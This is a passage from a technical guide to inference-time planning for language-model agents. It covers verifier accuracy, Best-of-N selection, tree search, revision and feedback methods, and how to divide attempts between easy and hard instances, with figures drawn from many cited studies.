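| Attempts | Some candidate is valid | Agent submits a valid plan | Agent submits an invalid plan | Verifier accepts nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 10% | 86% |
| 5 | 23% | 17% | 36% | 47% |
| 10 | 40% | 25% | 53% | 22% |
| 20 | 64% | 31% | 65% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 32% | 68% | under 1% |

The second and third columns are easy to confuse. The chance that some candidate is valid, the first factor in Yang and colleagues' formula, is also called coverage or pass@N. Many papers report coverage because it is simple to measure when the correct answers are known. Coverage is still rising after 20 attempts, when the chance that the agent submits a valid plan has almost stopped rising. Iyengar found a similar gap in real data. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct made thousands of attempts at each of 128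 mathematics problems, coverage reached 98%, but the accuracy of choosing the most common answer stayed at about 43%.

False acceptances do less damage when there are only a few attempts. Iyengar proves that they lower the success rate by at most $N \times f$, compared with a verifier that has the same $t$ and never accepts an invalid plan. With three attempts and an $f$ of 0.5%, the success rate falls by at most 1.5 percentage points.

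A low $t$ has the opposite pattern, because an agent that wrongly rejects a valid plan can usually write another if it has attempts left. Iyengar's data include a coding agent that fixes bugs in real software, with a language model checking its fixes. When the agent had one attempt per bug, filtering through the checker lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker discarded correct fixes and the agent could not try again.

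### Evidence from programming exercises

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gave the first full account of this ceiling, and later studies build on it. Stroebl and colleagues used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises with unit tests. Other researchers had already added many more tests to both. The study treated the original tests as the verifier and the extended ones as the truth, so a false acceptance was a program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. In one exercise, the program had to return the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution turned decimals into whole numbers, and the original tests missed this because they contained only whole numbers.

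They collected at least 200 programs per exercise from each model on HumanEval, and 50 on MBPP. Among the programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. For many weak models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's success rate on a single attempt, so no number of attempts would let them match it. The effect came largely from exercises with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval exercises, more than a tenth of the accepted programs were wrong.

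Stroebl and colleagues then scored the results so that a correct program earned one point, a wrong program that passed the tests lost a fixed number of points, and returning nothing scored zero. When a wrong program lost four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even though there was no penalty for making more attempts. Across all settings the best limit was often below ten, and when the penalty for errors was large enough it was zero. However, the Code Llama models could use many more attempts when the penalty was small, and Stroebl and colleagues had no explanation for this.

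Extra attempts can do harm when a set mixes easy and hard exercises. The share of valid answers among accepted ones stays constant for each exercise, but it falls across the set. Easy exercises get an accepted answer within an attempt or two, so later acceptances come mostly from hard ones, where accepted answers are less often valid.

A simplified model by Stroebl and colleagues, using values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B, shows how quickly accepted programs become less reliable on later attempts. In the model, 58% of exercises are easy, and each attempt at them has a 0.87 chance of being correct. The other 42% are hard, with a chance of 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones, so 96% of accepted programs are correct on the easy exercises and 37% on the hard ones. Across all exercises, 16% of the programs accepted on the first attempt are wrong, 42%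 on the second and 58% on the third. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the agent should stop after two attempts.

The same reasoning gives a rule for single instances. If using an invalid plan does $c$ times as much harm as using a valid plan does good, the agent should use an accepted plan only when the chance that it is valid exceeds $c/(1+c)$. For $c = 4$, this threshold is 80%. If also $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, the agent should use accepted plans only on instances with a pass rate above about 0.31, and otherwise report that it found no reliable plan.

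The term "false positive rate" causes some confusion in this literature. Stroebl and colleagues use it for the share of *accepted* programs that are wrong, which is higher for weak models. $f$ is the share of *wrong* programs that the tests accept, which Iyengar found is higher for strong models. On HumanEval, $f$ ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication, but the two results concern different quantities. Both can be true because strong models write few wrong programs. For example, if the weak model had a pass rate of 0.1 and the strong one 0.9, with these values of $f$, 88% of the weak model's accepted programs would be correct, compared with 97% of the strong model's.

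In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) varied the verifier's strength directly. They took 28 competitive programming problems that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, solved sometimes but less than 70% of the time. Their seven verifiers ranged from one that accepted everything to the full set of tests. For three of the verifiers in between, they chose tests that rejected about 25%, 50% or 75% of a sample of wrong programs. Generating more programs helped mainly when the verifier was strong, as the formula predicts.

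Raising $p$ also raises the ceiling, which is how Yoshiyama and colleagues' own method works. Before attempting a problem, the model trains on related practice problems it has written. This changes the model's weights, so it is not strictly inference-time planning. Without any verifier, the method raised the share of correct submissions by 35 percentage points, and its results hardly depended on the verifier's strength. But the method gained almost nothing on the nine problems with pass rates of 0.1 or less. With the strongest verifiers, ordinary sampling did slightly better on those problems, because the tests could pick out the rare correct program.

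### Picking the candidate with the highest score

Many systems have the verifier score each candidate and then submit the one with the highest score, a method called Best-of-N. A candidate can score highest because it is good or because the verifier overrates it. As the number of candidates grows, the top scorer becomes more likely to be overrated.

If a judge that rates itineraries tends to overlook travel times, its top-rated candidate out of four may well be valid. But out of 400, a few will look efficient only because they leave no time to travel between places, and the judge is likely to choose one of those.

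Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, work out a simple case in which scores and true quality both follow bell curves, with correlation $\rho$ between them. In units of one standard deviation from the average,

$$E[\text{quality of the chosen candidate}] = \rho \cdot E[\text{highest of } N \text{ scores}]$$

The highest of 10 scores is 1.5 on average, and the highest of 1,000 is 3.2. With $\rho = 0.5$, going from 10 to 1,000 candidates raises the true quality of the chosen one from about 0.8 to 1.6. The judge's overestimate also doubles, from about 0.8 to 1.6. In this model, extra candidates always help a little, though much less than they would with a perfectly accurate score.

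Real scores can do worse because their errors are systematic, and a large pool of candidates is likely to include wrong answers that score highly. Iyengar shows that as $N$ grows, success depends only on the fraction of top-scoring candidates that are correct. This fraction can be higher or lower than the average for all accepted candidates. On a set of mathematics problems, choosing the answer with the highest combined score from many scorers gave 86–93% correct answers, compared with about 81% when language models accepted or rejected each answer. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same combined score gave about 43%, compared with 46–49% from a single judge's verdict.

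In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a reward model to choose among programs written by Qwen3-235B, a large open model, for five sets of competition problems. Going from 8 candidate programs to 64 lowered accuracy on all five sets. On problems from the CodeForces website, accuracy fell from 39.7%, which is what picking a program at random would have scored, to 34.4%. The results were mixed when a smaller model wrote the programs.

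With Ma and colleagues' own verifier, results improved on all five sets as the number of candidates grew, reaching 50.9% on CodeForces. The verifier finds inputs on which two candidates give different outputs, runs all the candidates on those inputs, and favours the programs whose outputs agree most often with the rest. It isn't sound, because most of the candidates could share the same mistake. But it scores programs by their outputs, so a program doesn't score higher just for looking correct.

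Reddy M and Karmakar tested language models as judges of short programs, without letting them run the code. When choosing between 2 candidates, the weaker judge achieved 84% of what perfect selection would have achieved, but this fell to 73% with 32 candidates. The stronger judge fell from 86% to 82%, which could be chance. In a separate experiment with artificial programs, a crude learned scorer began to choose worse programs beyond about 500 candidates. When they repeated this with a richer set of programs, the crude scorer levelled off and a stronger one kept improving through 4,096 candidates. So a decline isn't inevitable, and a better scorer can at least postpone it.

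A judge can overrate programs that weren't written to deceive it. When Reddy M and Karmakar took the most overrated of 32 ordinary programs for each problem, the weaker judge's score exceeded the true score by an average of 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a model was instructed to write programs that would deceive the judge, the judge underrated them by 0.21 on average, mostly because they turned out to be correct.

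A common repair is to adjust the scores so that a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of success. This can't solve the problem if the adjustment keeps the candidates in the same order, because the same candidate still comes first.

### How to measure $t$ and $f$

The formula is only useful with measured values of $t$ and $f$. The procedure is simple, though it can take a lot of labelling:

1. Run the planner in the configuration that will go into service, on instances like those it will meet. Make several attempts per instance.
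2. Label every candidate as valid or invalid, by hand or with a sound verifier that may be too slow or expensive for everyday use.
3. Group the instances into difficulty levels by pass rate.
4. Run the verifier on all the candidates without showing it the labels, and calculate $t$ and $f$ for each level.
5. Run it several more times on the same candidates, and count how often it accepts the same invalid ones.

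The labelled sample has to include plans that the verifier rejects. Labelling only the accepted plans shows what share of them are valid. That is an easy way to monitor a deployed agent, but it doesn't show how the share would change on harder instances.

The labels also need checking. Ma and colleagues found two programs that had passed every test for the same competition problem but gave different answers, 159 and 167, to a new valid input. A builder who treated those tests as ground truth would have counted both programs as correct and underestimated $f$.

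Showing that $f$ is small requires a large sample. If the verifier accepts none of about 600 invalid candidates, one can be 95% confident that $f$ is below 0.5%. At a pass rate of 0.05, a sample of about 630 candidates would contain about 600 invalid candidates but only about 30 valid ones. The estimate of $t$ would therefore be rough, but $t$ has little effect on the share at that pass rate. The candidates should come from many instances, because a model often repeats the same mistake on one instance.

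Measuring a verifier's accuracy separately at each difficulty level matters because it can change with difficulty. On GPQA, Iyengar used a small labelled sample to predict how much success would rise if each answer got nine judge verdicts instead of one. With 64 candidates, the predicted gain was 10.0 percentage points using a single average accuracy for all questions, and 4.6 points using accuracy measured separately for each question. The actual gain was 4.8 points.

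The last step of the procedure shows whether voting is worthwhile. Suppose three checks with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$ make independent errors, and the agent accepts a plan when at least two of them accept it. Then $f$ falls to 2.8% and $t$ rises to 97.2%, so at a pass rate of 0.05, the share of accepted plans that are valid rises from 32% to 65%. If all three checks always make the same mistakes, the share stays at 32% even though the agent runs three times as many checks. A builder can tell these cases apart by measuring what percentage of invalid candidates at least two checks accept. About 3% would suggest independent errors, and close to 10% would mean that voting is nearly useless.

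Iyengar's data contain examples of both. On the mathematics problems, at least six of eight language model judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. Taking the majority of nine verdicts raised $f$ from 50.7% to 53.4% and $t$ from 93.1% to 95.5%. Because $f$ grew by a larger factor, $t/f$ fell slightly. On GPQA, voting cut $f$ by a quarter and raised $t$ by 7%.

Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, explain why repeated scoring stops helping. Let $m$ be the chance that a model gives a particular wrong answer at least as high a score as a particular correct one. They split this error into two parts:

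$$m = m^2 + m(1-m)$$

The second part, $m(1-m)$, is variance, the inconsistency between one scoring and the next. Averaging many scores removes it by pushing $m$ towards 0 or 1. The first part, $m^2$, is bias, and it disappears only if $m$ goes to 0. If a model usually scores the wrong answer higher, averaging makes it do so more consistently. In tests where two models judged their own answers to mathematics, coding and puzzle problems, Buvanesh and colleagues estimated that bias would make up 91–99% of the error that remained as computation grew. Their best scoring method, which compares random groups of four answers, still fell an average of 14.3 points short of coverage with 128 candidates.

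When the planner changes, a verifier that gives scores may need a new threshold. Iyengar tested 19 reward models on wrong answers from Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the reward models accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers than of the smaller model's. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each Llama model so that $t$ was 90% for both, only 9 did.

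## Choosing how plans are generated and searched

A *search method* generates candidate plans, extends or revises them, and selects one to submit. Two search methods can give very different results with the same model and verifier, partly because they use the verifier at different times. Some check only finished plans, while others score a plan after every step or interrupt the model while it is still reasoning.

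The table shows counts of what five methods would do on the eight-friend instance with modest settings. Each step of a plan is the choice of the next friend.

| Method | Setting | Calls to write plans or steps | Checks | When the verifier acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long chain of reasoning | One attempt | 1 | 1 | After the finished plan |
| Best-of-N | 10 candidates | 10, all at once | 10 | After each finished plan |
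| Revision | Up to 10 rounds | Up to 10, one after another | Up to 10 | Between rounds |
| Tree of Thoughts | 3 next steps per partial plan; best 2 plans kept | 15 | 39 | After each added friend |
| REBASE | 10 branches | About 80 | About 80 | After each added friend |

The checks add model calls only if the verifier is a model. The number of calls is only a rough measure of compute, since one call may produce a single line in a tree search or thousands of tokens in a chain of reasoning.

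### Searching through finished plans

In Best-of-N, the agent sends the same prompt $N$ times, with enough randomness that the answers can differ, and uses the verifier to pick one of the finished plans. This typically fails when the model keeps producing the same plan. On the eight-friend instance, for example, a sensible first try puts Hugo last because he leaves last. If the model is very likely to produce that order, all ten of ten attempts may use it, and even a perfect verifier can then only reject them all. *Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths* (2026) proposes drawing up $k$ different outlines first and having each attempt follow its own outline. One outline might be to visit friends in the order they leave. Another, which leads to the valid order here, might be to find the long waits and fill them with whoever is most flexible.

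A common failure in revision is a repair that moves the problem elsewhere in the plan. If the objection is that Hugo's meeting overruns by 15 minutes, the model might put Hugo just before Gita. His meeting then fits, from 17:00 to 18:00, but Gita leaves at 18:00, so there is no time left to meet her.

*Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods using Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, and a program that scored each plan and listed its faults. It also tested its own method, Mind Evolution, which keeps a population of plans and has the model write improved plans from up to five earlier ones, favouring those with high scores. For each new plan, the model first analyses the faults in the role of a critic, then fixes them in the role of an author. Each search method could generate up to 800 plans per instance.

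| Method | TravelPlanner | Trip Planning | Meeting Planning | Calls per meeting instance | Cost per meeting instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5.6% | 20.6% | 20.8% | 1 | $0.001 |
| Best-of-N | 55.6% | 77.2% | 69.4% | 444 | $0.39 |
| Revision, in 10 separate threads | 82.8% | 74.4% | 62.0% | 484 | $2.53 |
| Mind Evolution | 95.6% | 96.2% | 85.0% | 406 | $0.52 |
| o1-preview, one attempt | 11.7% | 36.2% | 44.2% | 1 | $0.47 |

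Best-of-N did slightly better than revision on trips and meetings but much worse on TravelPlanner. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because TravelPlanner has unstated commonsense rules, which the model could learn only from the program's feedback. Each revision call included the conversation so far, so revision used an average of 32 million input tokens per meeting instance, compared with 4 million for Best-of-N.

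Mind Evolution did best on all three tasks, at a cost much closer to that of Best-of-N. Keeping the plans varied seems to have helped. It solved 77.4% of ten-city trips with a single population of plans, and 87.5% with four separate populations that passed copies of their best plans to one another after each generation.

These gains depend on the checker. The program applied each benchmark's own rules, including those missing from the requests, so false acceptances were hardly a concern. A builder who uses a language model as the verifier can't expect hundreds of candidates to help this much.

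### Searching through partial plans

Tree search tries to catch bad choices early by scoring plans before they are complete. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, describe a version that works as follows:

1. The builder decides what counts as one step, such as the next friend to visit.
2. The model proposes several next steps for each partial plan.
3. The model judges each extended plan, for example as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible".
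4. The search keeps the best few and repeats the process until the plans are complete.

This is the breadth-first version. A depth-first version follows the most promising branch until that branch finishes or is judged unpromising, then backs up and tries another.

On the Game of 24, GPT-4 solved 4% of a set of hard games when it reasoned step by step, and 74% with a tree search that kept five partial solutions at each level. Even when a game counted as solved if any of 100 independent attempts was correct, the rate was only 49%. About 60% of the single attempts had already failed after the first equation, so the search could save a lot of work by discarding such partial solutions at that point.

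The eight-friend instance is less suited to this approach. After the agent meets Ana and Ben, it is 11:00, and the agent can go to Chloe or Hugo without breaking a constraint. But if it visits Chloe, no order of the remaining friends works, and the first broken constraint may not appear until the eighth meeting. A program that checks the partial plan can't detect this unless it also searches ahead, so the score has to be a prediction.

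A model could easily rate this branch as the worse one, because Hugo is free until 19:00 and visiting him now uses up every spare minute before Chloe. That rating would be plausible but wrong. If the search drops this branch, only dead ends remain, and searching them further will not help. Even with a fairly good scorer, the search is likely to drop the right branch at some point in a long plan. If it has an independent 95% chance of keeping the right branch at each of the first seven choices, it has only about a 70% chance of still having that branch after the seventh.

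Yao and colleagues saw this happen on small crosswords, which they solved with the depth-first version. GPT-4 sometimes judged a correct word "impossible" because it didn't recognise it, such as "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum". The search solved 4 of 20 puzzles. With pruning turned off, it found correct solutions to 4 puzzles, including 3 that the pruning version had missed. But it submitted only one of the 4 solutions, and the share of words it got right fell from 60% to 41.5%. Pruning on wrong judgments made the search miss some solutions, but results were worse overall without pruning.

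REBASE, short for "reward balanced search", prunes less abruptly. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, use a process reward model to score each partial solution, and give better-scored ones more children. If $B$ is the number of children available at this level and $R_j$ is the score of partial plan $j$, that plan gets

$$W_j = \text{Round}\left(B\,\frac{e^{R_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{R_k/T}}\right)$$

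children. $T$ controls how strongly the search favours high scores. $B$ starts at the number of solutions wanted and shrinks as branches finish.

Suppose $B = 10$ and the reward model favours friends who leave early. It scores Ana–Ben–Chloe 0.8, Ana–Ben–Dev 0.6 and Ana–Ben–Hugo 0.2, although only Ana–Ben–Hugo can succeed. With $T = 0.5$, the branches get 5, 3 and 2 children, so Ana–Ben–Hugo stays in the search despite its low score. With $T = 0.2$, they get 7, 3 and 0, so the search drops it.

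On competition mathematics, REBASE reached 45.0% accuracy with 32 solutions from Mistral-7B, a small open model. Ordinary sampling reached 42.8% with 256 solutions and more than six times the computation. REBASE did better on the harder problems, and the two methods were about equal on easy ones. Wu and colleagues also found that Monte Carlo tree search did worse than ordinary sampling at every compute budget. That method uses much of its computation on trial completions to estimate how good a partial solution is.

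However, their reward model was larger than the model writing the solutions, and they had trained it to score mathematical steps. Few developers have such a reward model for their own planning task. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) names the computation required and unreliable rewards as the two main bottlenecks, and notes that extra search can lower accuracy when rewards are imperfect.

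### PlanGEN: the same scorer under three methods

PlanGEN, the framework by Parmar and colleagues, scores plans the same way under Best-of-N, Tree of Thoughts and REBASE, so the three search methods can be compared directly. One agent reads the request and lists its constraints in natural language. A verification agent then checks a plan against that list, writes out its reasoning and gives a whole-number score from −100 to 100. A plan that scores about 95 or more counts as verified. A third agent can choose the search method for each instance. All the agents are the same language model with different prompts.

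With five candidates, the Best-of-N version makes 11 calls: one to list the constraints, five to write plans and five to score them. The tree versions need three calls per expansion, one each to write a step, score it and check whether the plan is complete. REBASE was limited to 30 such calls per problem, and Tree of Thoughts to 20 rounds of exploration.

Best-of-N, the simplest method, did best on NATURAL PLAN. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, it scored 60.7% on calendars, 43.8% on meetings and 41.6% on trips. The model alone scored 48.9% on calendars. Best-of-N's lead over REBASE (59.9%) and Tree of Thoughts (59.1%) on the same 1,000 calendar instances is too small to mean much. On meetings and trips, Tree of Thoughts was the only version that didn't clearly beat the best baseline. This is probably because a model can check a finished schedule against a list of constraints but has to guess whether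 a partial one can be completed.

When the number of candidates rose from 5 to 20, accuracy stayed at about 53% on a set of olympiad mathematics problems and fell from 32.6% to 29.4% on physics. The scores may be what limits accuracy. Most successful answers scored between 80 and 100, but a small cluster of failures also scored around 80 to 90. A threshold of 95 would reject most of those failures, but best-of-N submits the highest-scoring plan even if it falls below the threshold.

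PlanGEN can also make results worse. On GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48.0% alone and 40.4% with PlanGEN's Best-of-N. The difference is 15 questions out of 198, so chance may explain part of it, but Gemini 2.0 Flash also dropped, from 60.1% to 56.8%. The same method raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's calendar score from 61.1% to 68.9%.

The constraints probably explain the difference. A calendar request states them, so the first agent only has to copy them out, but for a science question it has to supply them from its own knowledge of the science. In one published example, about telling apart two quantum states with different lifetimes, the agent listed averaging the lifetimes as a constraint, although the shorter one largely determines how far apart the energies must be. The mistake didn't affect the answer to that question, but a verifier using such a list could mark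 down correct solutions to other questions.

Parmar and colleagues published this work at a conference in November 2025, but it used models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models have since surpassed its results. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* reports that Gemini 3 Flash scored 93% on calendars, 84% on meetings and 98% on trips without any outer search. Those tests used only 50 instances per task and a language model as the judge, but the gap between these scores and the earlier results is far too large for those limitations to explain.

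GPT-5.4 did similarly well on calendars and meetings, but scored only 5% on trips. The benchmark counts a travel day towards both cities. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only towards the city of departure, and GPT-5.4 probably did the same. No search method can fix this, because the model's plans and the verifier's checks are based on different interpretations of the request.

### One long chain of reasoning

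Reasoning models do much of their searching inside a single call. On the eight-friend instance, such a model might try Hugo last, find that he leaves at 19:00, go back to the gap after Ben and finish the schedule from there. It uses no separate scorer and can return to an earlier choice at any point.

Turning on reasoning can matter more than anything else about the model. *BANGLAPLAN* (2026), a planning benchmark in Bangla, tested the same 27-billion-parameter model with and without reasoning. With reasoning, the model solved 76.9% of the instances that had a valid plan, up from 19.5%. The share of cases in which it wrongly reported that there was no solution fell from 41.0% to 2.0%.

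Longer chains seem to help because they contain more search. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructed search trees from models' written reasoning during a game tournament. Models that searched more won more often. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, built larger trees and won more games at a high reasoning setting than at a medium one, even though its weights were the same. However, the models' planning was short-sighted.

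A chain of reasoning can also produce valid plans that waste steps. Cheng and Ling (2026), in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, had models write complete solutions to a 4×4 sliding puzzle without tools, and split efficiency into three factors:

$$\text{SPE} = R \times Q \times E$$

$R$ measures how reliably the model makes legal moves, $Q$ how often its legal plans reach the goal, and $E$ how efficient the completed plans are. Some models completed every trial, so their $R$ and $Q$ were perfect, but their $E$ fell as the puzzles needed longer solutions. A verifier that tests only whether plans are valid would not detect this loss of efficiency.

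A more serious failure is that the model may find a valid plan and then talk itself out of it. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SafeInferCom*, built a monitor that can detect this:

1. When the model writes a word such as "wait", "alternatively" or "hmm", the system pauses it and saves its state.
2. In a copy, the system asks the model to write down the plan implied by its reasoning so far.
3. VAL checks that plan.
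4. The system deletes the copy, and the original continues as if nothing had happened.

They applied it to 500 instances from five classical planning domains, using three sizes of an open reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In Miconic, the lift domain, 27 of the largest model's 32 failed runs (84.4%) contained a valid plan. In the other four domains together, only about 2 of 54 failed runs did, so this model discarded good plans mainly in Miconic.

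Missed errors were much more widespread. When an intermediate plan contained an illegal action, the models revised it by the next checkpoint less than 37% of the time, at every size. The extracted plans matched human annotations at only 87.5% of 128 checkpoints, but extraction errors are unlikely to explain such a low revision rate.

If the monitor finds that the intermediate plan is valid, the full system, SafeInferCom, stops the model and returns that plan. If the plan is legal but incomplete, the model continues reasoning. If the plan contains an illegal action, the system inserts VAL's error report into the reasoning, and after three identical errors in a row it tells the model to rethink its approach.

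| Method | 7B model | 14B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 10.4% | 54.8% | 82.8% |
| Stop at the first valid plan | 13.0% | 60.0% | 88.6% |
| SafeInferCom | 14.2% | 78.2% | 93.2% |
| Revision of finished plans, up to 3 rounds | 13.6% | 83.2% | 92.6% |
| SafeInferCom with revision | 19.6% | 90.8% | 98.4% |
| Fast Downward | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For the 14B model, correcting errors helped much more than rescuing valid plans, which added only about five points by itself. Ordinary revision did better than SafeInferCom at this size but used about 25% more tokens. Combining the two worked best and used slightly fewer tokens than revision alone. The 7B model gained little from any of these methods because it rarely got close to a valid plan.

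The classical planner Fast Downward solved every instance, so SafeInferCom is unnecessary for these five domains. The case for it is stronger in VirtualHome, a household-chore simulator that has a plan checker but no ready-made planner. There, SafeInferCom raised the 14B model's success rate from 20% to 59%, and to 69% with revision, using more than six times the tokens of a single attempt. The method requires access to the model's full reasoning and internal state. Providers of closed models rarely allow this, so their customers would have to rely on checking finished plans.

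### What kind of feedback helps

Most of these methods pass feedback from the verifier to the model, and what that feedback contains can matter a great deal. Lee and colleagues tested a version of Mind Evolution that gave the model only scores, and it solved 76.1% of TravelPlanner instances. An otherwise similar version that also described each plan's faults solved 91.1%. Removing the critic's analysis also hurt performance, so the model seems to benefit from working out what a fault implies before it rewrites the plan.

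A fault description can be accurate but still incomplete. "Hugo's meeting ends 15 minutes late" doesn't point to the gap between Ben and Chloe. A more useful message would be that the agent has 90 minutes in that gap, exactly enough for two journeys and an hour with Hugo. But the checker has to do part of the planning to write that message.

In *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, Kumar and Cohen (2026) tested feedback that gives the correct answer for one small step. The model writes its plan as a trace of simple function calls, such as one that lists the moves available from a square. On a set of training instances, a program finds the first illegal action in each plan and adds the correct output for that step to the prompt. For example, if the model tried to walk through a wall at square (3,4), the added line shows that the only moves from there are north and south.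 After training, the prompt stays fixed, and the model plans in a single call with no verifier.

The table shows some of their results with DeepSeek V3 on an 8×8 grid with two rooms and on five-block Blocksworld. "Legal" means the plan contained no illegal action, and "solved" means it also reached the goal.

| Method | Grid: legal | Grid: solved | Blocksworld: legal | Blocksworld: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
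| Plain prompt | 16% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Tree of Thoughts, within one prompt | 33% | 12% | 50% | 40% |
| Self-critique, 5 rounds | 51% | 44% | 49% | 49% |
| Verifier feedback on each action | 55% | 45% | 51% | 51% |
| Function-call format only | 40% | 33% | 50% | 48% |
| Function-call format with corrections | 89% | 89% | 68% | 66% |

The best of the other methods on the grid, a majority vote over five attempts, produced legal plans 59% of the time. About 2,000 characters of corrections also outperformed 20,000 characters of complete worked solutions to similar instances. The solutions raised the share of solved grids to only 9%. Kumar and Cohen think the corrections did better because a complete solution shows that a plan works but leaves the model to infer why each step is allowed.

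The comparison with live verifier feedback is not entirely fair, because the corrections came from 60 training instances and many of them would apply directly to the test grid. The Tree of Thoughts row is also not a fair test of tree search, since the model had to simulate the whole tree in one response. Still, the results suggest a simple improvement for recurring tasks. If a verifier keeps rejecting plans for the same reason, the builder can add a correct example of the failing step to the prompt, so that the model doesn't have to fix the same mistake through revision every time.

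Planning gets worse when some of the feedback is wrong, but it doesn't fail completely. On a 10×10 maze, 57% of Claude Haiku 4.5's plans were legal with accurate corrections, and 36% were legal when half of the corrections were random. Corrections from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked about as well as the half-random set, with 35% of plans legal.

Local corrections also don't teach a model to look ahead. In full Sokoban, where a pushed box can get stuck for good, 46% of plans were legal but only 20% reached the goal. Pushing a box into a corner is legal when the move is made, just as visiting Chloe third is. For some tasks, Kumar and Cohen also corrected the first legal but wasteful move, which is closer to the decision that caused the failure. But they needed a planner to identify such moves, and a builder who has a planner can often use it to write the plan.

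### When outer search is worth its cost

A strong reasoning model makes outer search unnecessary when it already solves nearly all instances at the difficulty the agent will face. The tests in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* show both situations. Its system has language models translate the request into PDDL, repair the translation over several rounds and hand it to a classical planner. On four PlanBench tasks, this raised GPT-5.4's average success from 28% to 98%. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 98% with or without the system, so the extra work gained nothing. (GPT-5.4's unaided score is surprisingly low compared with what GPT-5 achieved on much larger instances, so the settings may explain part of its gain.)

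Extra components can also lower performance. On Sokoban puzzles with very long corridors, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 78% on its own and 20% with the system. In the travel-planning tests of *TripScore*, a tree search lowered the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from −1.00 to −2.62. Search makes a small model propose and judge more steps, which helps little if it proposes and judges them poorly.

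Search helps when the model sometimes succeeds and the builder has a reliable check. GPT-5.4 had the highest score in the *TripScore* tests when outside critics sent its plans back for revision, 3.13 compared with 1.81 for a direct answer. But a plan took 107 seconds to produce instead of 28. A user planning next month's holiday might accept that wait, but someone chatting with an assistant probably wouldn't.

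For most builders, it makes sense to start with one attempt by a reasoning model and a check of the finished plan. If the check fails, they can try a round or two of revision with a specific error report, then a few fresh attempts in case the revisions keep using the same approach. Tree search is harder to justify because it needs a scorer that can tell which partial plans can still succeed. A builder should test the scorer on partial plans with known outcomes before letting it discard any.

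A cheap model given many attempts can compete with an expensive one if the check is sound. If each attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, finding a valid plan takes $1/p$ attempts and costs $c/p$ on average. Ignoring delay and the cost of checking, a model that costs 20 times as much per attempt is therefore cheaper overall only if each attempt is more than 20 times as likely to succeed.

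This rule holds for a single instance, but averages over a whole task can be very misleading. Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 5.6% of TravelPlanner instances in one attempt, which suggests that about 18 attempts would normally be enough. But in Lee and colleagues' experiment, Best-of-N used an average of 472 calls, and 44% of instances still had no valid plan after up to 800 attempts.

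## Dividing effort between easy and hard instances

An agent that gives every instance the same computation limit can waste most of its computation on instances it never solves. In the TravelPlanner experiment by Lee and colleagues, about three-quarters of all Best-of-N calls went to instances that never got a valid plan, assuming every unsolved instance used its full 800 attempts.

The hardest instances need the most attempts. Giving them the most works well if the budget is large enough to solve most of them, and badly otherwise.

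### The value of one more attempt

Suppose the agent must fix the number of attempts for each instance in advance. An attempt that follows $k$ others on the same instance makes a difference only if all $k$ fail and it succeeds. If attempts are independent, it therefore adds

$$p(1-p)^k$$

to the expected number of solved instances. The table gives this value for three instances with pass rates of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.01.

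| Attempt | $p$ = 0.9 | $p$ = 0.3 | $p$ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.900 | 0.300 | 0.010 |
| 2nd | 0.090 | 0.210 | 0.010 |
| 3rd | 0.009 | 0.147 | 0.010 |
| 7th | under 0.001 | 0.035 | 0.009 |
| 10th | under 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.009 |
| 11th | under 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.009 |

With nine attempts to divide, the agent should pick the nine largest values, which puts two attempts on the easy instance, seven on the middle one and none on the hardest. This solves 1.91 instances on average, compared with 1.69 for an equal split of three attempts each and 1.47 for a split of 1, 2 and 6 that gives the hardest instance the most.

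The first attempt on the hardest instance is worth 0.01. The first two attempts on the easy instance and the first ten on the middle one are each worth more, so the hardest instance gets an attempt only when the budget reaches thirteen.

For a given $k$, the value is highest at $p = 1/(k+1)$. A first attempt is worth most on the easiest instance, but a tenth attempt is worth most on an instance with a pass rate of 0.1. Jinhyung Bae, in *Give Up to Get More*, derives the best number of attempts for any pass rate. With $r = -\ln(1-p)$, and treating attempts as divisible, it is

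$$k^* = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\ln(r/\lambda)}{r}\right)$$

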